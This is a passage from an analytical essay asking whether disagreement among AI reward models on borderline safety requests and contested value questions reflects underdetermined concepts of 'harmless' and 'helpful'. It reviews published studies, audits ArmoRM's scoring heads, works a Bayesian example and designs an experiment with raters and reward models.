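To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask competent speakers whether each rule is an acceptable way to make the word more exact. If the speakers accept both of the developers' rules, the word's meaning probably left the question open, and either rule could settle it. If they accept only one, the meaning already settled the question, and the reward models that disagreed had failed to learn it.

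Raters given a clear rule may still disagree for different reasons. They may interpret a term in the rule differently, as the two judges did with factual accuracy, or disagree about what will happen to the man. They may also apply the rule in the same way but prefer different answers because some of them think it is a bad rule. Asking raters separately whether an answer meets the rule and whether it is the better answer would distinguish this last kind of disagreement from the others.

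## The argument from clustered disagreement to underdetermined concepts

Suppose reward models disagree about tattoo guides and national service more often than about pancake recipes. It is tempting to conclude that "harmless" and "helpful" have no settled application to the first two. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Reward models make opposite choices more often on borderline requests and contested value questions than on matched ordinary pairs.
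2. Training noise does not explain the excess.
3. Differences in base models, data and labelling instructions do not explain it either.
4. The scores express a grasp of "harmless" or "helpful", not surface features such as apologies or length.
5. The best explanation left is that the concepts are underdetermined in these cases.

### Whether there is an excess to explain

Nobody has published the comparison that the argument's first step requires, and some tests that could have supplied it exclude the relevant cases. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, drops a safety prompt if any answer to it contains a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that". A test with the disputed cases removed is not evidence for or against the argument.

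The closest evidence on political questions comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026). The researchers trained a small reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of the same data. Each preference pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. For each pair, they calculated the average probability that the models gave to the user's choice, separately for the models that had trained on the pair and those that hadn't.

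In PRISM, the collection of conversations that Elle also used, some pairs had middling averages on both measures. These pairs typically contained opinionated answers to politically charged questions. The models only partly learned them even when trained on them, probably because users with opposite opinions had chosen opposite answers, though Verhoeven and colleagues call this interpretation tentative.

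An average near 50% doesn't show how often two models disagree. If 20 models all give the user's choice a probability of 55%, the average is 55% and no two of them disagree. If 11 give it 100% and nine give it 0%, the average is also 55%, but two models picked at random disagree 52% of the time. The researchers have the scores needed to tell these cases apart.

### Whether chance explains it

Reward models could disagree more on borderline pairs just because noise is more likely to change which response scores higher when the margin is small. Banerjee and colleagues found a lot of variation in all four parts of RewardBench, but even equal noise everywhere could cause more disagreement on borderline pairs.

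Chance may also have a larger effect on refusals. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models did best when the preferred answer complied and the other didn't, and substantially worse when the preferred answer was a refusal. They conclude that reward models generalise to compliance but have to memorise refusals. If so, the score of an unfamiliar refusal could depend heavily on which refusals were in the training sample. Chance in the choice of data has as little to do with the meaning of "harmless" as chance in the seed.

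Researchers can deal with both problems by matching pairs on the ratio of the margin to the noise, which they can estimate by training with several random seeds. Two models with the same base model, data and instructions should then disagree about equally often on borderline and ordinary pairs. Any extra disagreement on borderline pairs has to come from differences between training recipes.

### Whether the models were answering the same question

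Two reward models contradict each other only if they were trained to judge the same thing. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a rubric for AI judges on XSTest's harmful prompts that rewards an "immediate, unambiguous refusal" with a brief reason and penalises any compliance. The rubrics Malik and colleagues used for RewardBench 2 allow partial refusals where appropriate.

Suppose one answer to the request for a homemade tattoo gun refuses outright, and another withholds the building instructions but explains how to sterilise a needle. A reward model trained on labels from the first rubric should prefer the outright refusal, and one trained on labels from the second could well prefer the other answer. Each preference would be correct under its own rubric, and the two would not contradict each other because the rubrics measure different things.

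Even one reward model can contain two versions of "helpful". *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 scoring heads. Each head predicts one kind of rating, and the ratings come from eight datasets. Two heads predict helpfulness. One uses ratings from 200 people in the United States, and the other uses ratings from GPT-4, which followed a different rubric. The researchers kept the two heads separate because of these differences.

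Reward models also differ because they are built on different base models, as Christian and colleagues showed with Llama and Gemma. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* reports that a better choice of base model can improve performance by up to 14% over the most common choice, so some disagreement may just be between a good reward model and a worse one.

A defender can reply, probably correctly in some cases, that developers write different rubrics because "harmless" leaves them room to. But a company that makes a homework app for children and one that serves hospitals would write different rubrics even if they meant the same thing by "harmful".

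More seriously, the third step proves too much. A reward model's scores depend on its base model, its data and labels, its training settings and its random seed, so any excess disagreement must come from at least one of these. An underdetermined concept can affect scores only through the labels, by leaving raters or the people who instruct them free to choose differently.

The argument can survive this if we distinguish two levels of explanation. The reward models' scores might differ because their training labels differ, and the labels might differ because the concept is unsettled. Similarly, two old maps might put a village on different sides of a border because their makers copied different surveys, and the surveys might differ because no treaty fixed the border there.

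So the third step should be that the labels differ in these cases, and that mistakes, missing facts, opposed values and different purposes don't explain why. This is much harder to show, and most of the evidence for it would have to come from people. Disagreement between reward models could at most suggest which cases to ask people about.

### Whether the scores are about harm

The fourth step works if a reward model's scores depend on whatever leads people to call an answer harmful. The model doesn't need to understand harm the way a person does, just as a thermometer can measure temperature without understanding it. But there is good evidence that the scores often depend on other things.

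Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 AI judges two answers that were identical except that one began with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond. For example, when the request was for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, both answers contained the tweets. The two answers were equally unsafe, so the right verdict was a tie. In a more realistic test, the researchers compared the answers of two chatbots, added the apology to all the answers of one, and measured how much its win rate changed.

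| AI judge | Share choosing the apologetic copy minus share choosing the original | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 |
| Command R | −49% | −8 |

GPT-4 Turbo and Command R must have preferred opposite copies in at least 46% of the comparisons, although the copies didn't differ in safety. A meaningless phrase can therefore produce a lot of disagreement on the kind of prompt the argument is about. However, both judges are older chat models following instructions, not trained reward models, and the effect was much smaller in the realistic test.

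Trained reward models have similar weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases, including one toward the styles of particular language models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the language model that wrote each answer in PRISM was the strongest predictor of how well their reward models did. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports that removing the problem statement from reasoning tasks barely changes the scores. If the same were true of refusals, a score could hardly reflect whether an answer was harmful as a reply to that particular request.

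However, Zheng and colleagues found that most reward models changed their rankings when the user stated a malicious motive, which a model that only counted apologies wouldn't do. Reward models seem to respond to both content and surface features, so researchers need to measure how much each contributes to a given disagreement.

*DynaCF* (2026) offers a way to do this. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise features such as formatting, length and tone while keeping the content, and leaves the other answer unchanged. If the margin between their scores goes from 0.8 to −0.3, it has changed by 1.1 and the preference has flipped. However, the measure counts any negative margin after the rewrite as a flip, even if the reward model already preferred the other answer before the rewrite, and it treats pairs that have no usable rewrite as perfectly stable. A study of borderline requests should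 count only real reversals and exclude pairs that have no usable rewrite.

### The audit of ArmoRM's scoring heads

ArmoRM makes it possible to check whether a score called "safety" tracks safety. A small network reads the prompt and decides how much weight each of the 19 heads gets, so that safety can count for more in a dangerous request than in a mathematics problem. The final score is the weighted sum. Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues first corrected each one:

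corrected score = original score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each head so that its corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset.

An informal audit measured how often each of the original heads gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. A head passed if it did this at least 65% of the time and met two further statistical conditions.

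| Dataset | Pairs | Heads that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 800 | 1 of 19 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 17 of 19 |
| HelpSteer2, pairs that differ in overall quality | 799 | 18 of 19 |

On Anthropic's data, the safety head was right 52.0% of the time and the helpfulness head 42.9%, but the safety head reached 85.1% on RewardBench. The audit attributes this difference to the datasets. In natural preference data, the preferred answer may be safer, clearer and better informed all at once, so no single quality predicts the choice well, whereas more structured tests isolate one quality at a time.

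The audit reports that only one head predicted human judgement above chance on Anthropic's data, which is too harsh. The truthfulness head was right 59.9% of the time, which is well above chance for 800 pairs but below the 65% threshold. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time on a small sample, so they might have missed the threshold too. The audit also used the first 800 pairs instead of a random selection. If most of those came from the harmlessness task, a helpfulness head would be expected to be wrong often, as Anthropic's helpfulness-trained models were.

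The audit may also have attributed some results, possibly including those for safety, to the wrong heads. Wang and colleagues list all 19 heads on ArmoRM's download page, and none is called "harmlessness", "engagement", "relevance" or "depth", although the audit reports results under those names. The one head that passed on Anthropic's data was "readability", but the only readability head on the list rates computer code.

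The verbosity head does seem to measure verbosity. It was right on 95.0% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the audit picked to differ a lot in verbosity and little in other ways, compared with 39.0% on Anthropic's data. Helpfulness was less distinct. On 200 pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness head was right 67.0% of the time, while the heads that the audit calls safety and harmlessness were each right 71.0% of the time. The four-point gap could be chance, but a head that measured only safety shouldn't predict helpfulness so well.

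Even on RewardBench, the safety head scored 95.0% on the offensive requests but only 60.3% on Do-Not-Answer. Starling-RM-34B and several other reward models showed a similar drop, so this head too may mostly detect refusals.

The audit supports the fourth step for clear cases, where reward models can evidently track the quality that people had in mind. Borderline pairs are more like Anthropic's data, since the two answers often differ in caution, length, tone and detail all at once. When two reward models disagree about such a pair, the scores don't show which of these differences the disagreement is about.

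### Working the inference with numbers

If the excess is real and the scores do depend on content, invented numbers can illustrate how much this would support the conclusion. Suppose that training noise, different labelling instructions and underdetermined concepts are equally likely explanations before we look at the data. Suppose also that noise has a 0.3 probability of producing the clustering, because it would do so only if borderline pairs happened to have smaller margins or more noise, and that the other two explanations each have a probability of 0.8.

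By Bayes's rule, the new probability of each explanation is its prior times the probability of the clustering if that explanation is true, divided by the sum of these products for all the explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of clustering | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Different instructions | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Underdetermined concepts | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

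Clustering roughly halves the probability that the disagreement is noise. It doesn't help us choose between different instructions and underdetermined concepts, because it was equally likely under both. Finding the same clustering in a hundred more reward models wouldn't help either. Anyone who thought different instructions were twice as likely as underdetermination beforehand should still think so afterwards.

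The 0.42 also depends on how few explanations are on the list. If we add inherited difference and surface features, each with the same prior as the others and a 0.6 probability of producing clustering, the probability of underdetermination falls to 0.26.

It would be stronger evidence if researchers averaged out the noise, gave separate groups of raters identical instructions, and still found the clustering. If that result has a probability of 0.1 under noise, 0.2 under different instructions and 0.7 under underdetermination, the posteriors in the table become 0.04, 0.21 and 0.75. Even then, the figure for underdetermination is too high, because raters with opposed values would also keep disagreeing under identical instructions. A moral realist could add that one of the groups may be wrong.

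### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell the explanations apart by changing something and seeing how the excess disagreement is affected. The table covers changes made one at a time.

| Explanation | Average the scores over more seeds | Add more data with the same kind of labels | State the asker's motive and other relevant facts | Give all raters one sharper rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
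| Training noise | Shrinks toward zero | Shrinks | Shrinks only if the facts make the margins larger | Shrinks only if the rule makes the margins larger |
| Inherited difference | Remains between base models | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks only if the facts make the margins larger | Shrinks if the new labels are clear enough to outweigh the base model |
| Different instructions | Remains | Remains, or grows as each model learns its own instructions better | Remains, unless the instructions differ only in what to assume about the asker | Disappears |
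| Underdetermined concepts | Remains between groups of raters who settle the cases differently | Remains between those groups | Remains | Disappears, but another acceptable rule can reverse the answer |

The best way to test whether a fact was missing is to state the facts. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that missing facts account for much of the doubt about neutral-sounding requests.

A more precise rule removes the disagreement under either of the last two explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need to try at least two such rules and ask competent speakers whether they accept both.

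### An experiment to separate them

The experiment would train 90 small reward models that differ in known ways, one for each combination of three base models, five seeds and six sets of labels. This number is manageable, since Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 on a single dataset and the earlier study of helpfulness and harmlessness used 54.

Six groups of raters would each label the same 20,000 training pairs, with two groups working under each of three instructions. The first instruction would only tell raters to choose the less harmful answer. The second would define harm by comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and the third by comparison with the person's condition before asking. The researchers would assign raters to groups at random and let them discuss difficult cases only within their own group.

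The random assignment makes opposed values a poor explanation for a difference between groups, because each group, if large enough, should contain about the same mix of libertarians and worriers. If the meaning of "harmless" and the facts settle a case, careful discussion should usually lead both groups to the same answer. Otherwise, the groups may adopt different conventions.

The test set would have 1,000 borderline pairs and 1,000 ordinary ones, matched on the ratio of margin to noise, on length and on which language models wrote the answers. Refusals would stay in the set. Each borderline pair would appear with and without the asker's motive, and with and without a rewrite that neutralises apologies, length and formatting. Contested value questions need a separate version of the experiment, with "helpful" in place of "harmless" and rules suited to that word.

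The researchers would then count sign disagreements between reward models that differ in one respect besides the seed. Here are invented results that would favour underdetermination:

| What differs besides the seed | Ordinary pairs | Borderline pairs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Base model | 24% | 26% | 2 points |
| Rater group, with only the word "harmful" | 22% | 34% | 12 points |
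| Rater group, with the same exact rule | 22% | 23% | 1 point |
| Exact rule | 25% | 49% | 24 points |

The first row is a check on the matching. In the third, two groups given the same instruction decided borderline cases differently, and in the fourth, an exact rule restored their agreement. The last row shows that the choice of rule matters a lot. If a separate panel of speakers also accepted both rules as reasonable ways to make "harmless" more exact, it would be hard to deny that the concept is underdetermined.

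A large excess in the second row would instead favour inherited difference. An excess in the last row but not the third would suggest that the ordinary word was clear enough and that developers create the disagreement by defining it differently. If adding the asker's motive eliminated the excess in the third row, the raters had been missing a fact. If removing the apologies eliminated it, the reward models had been responding to wording.

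Groups can also come to disagree for social reasons, such as when one confident member persuades the rest. That could happen on questions with a clear answer too, so the ordinary pairs provide a partial check. Six or eight groups per instruction would also be better than two. The researchers should ask raters separately which answer is more harmful and which is better overall. Otherwise a group that accepts more harm in exchange for more help would seem to have a different idea of harm.

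Five comparisons, each run with and without the motive and with and without the rewrite, make 20 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an apparent effect in one of them on average. *Reward Auditor* (2025) has the same problem when it checks reward models under ten kinds of perturbation, and uses a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the share of false discoveries. In its basic form, this procedure sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, at position k, that is no greater than 0.05 × k/20, and counts that result and all the smaller ones as discoveries. If only one of the 20 tests showed a real excess, its p-value would normally have to be 0.0025 or less.
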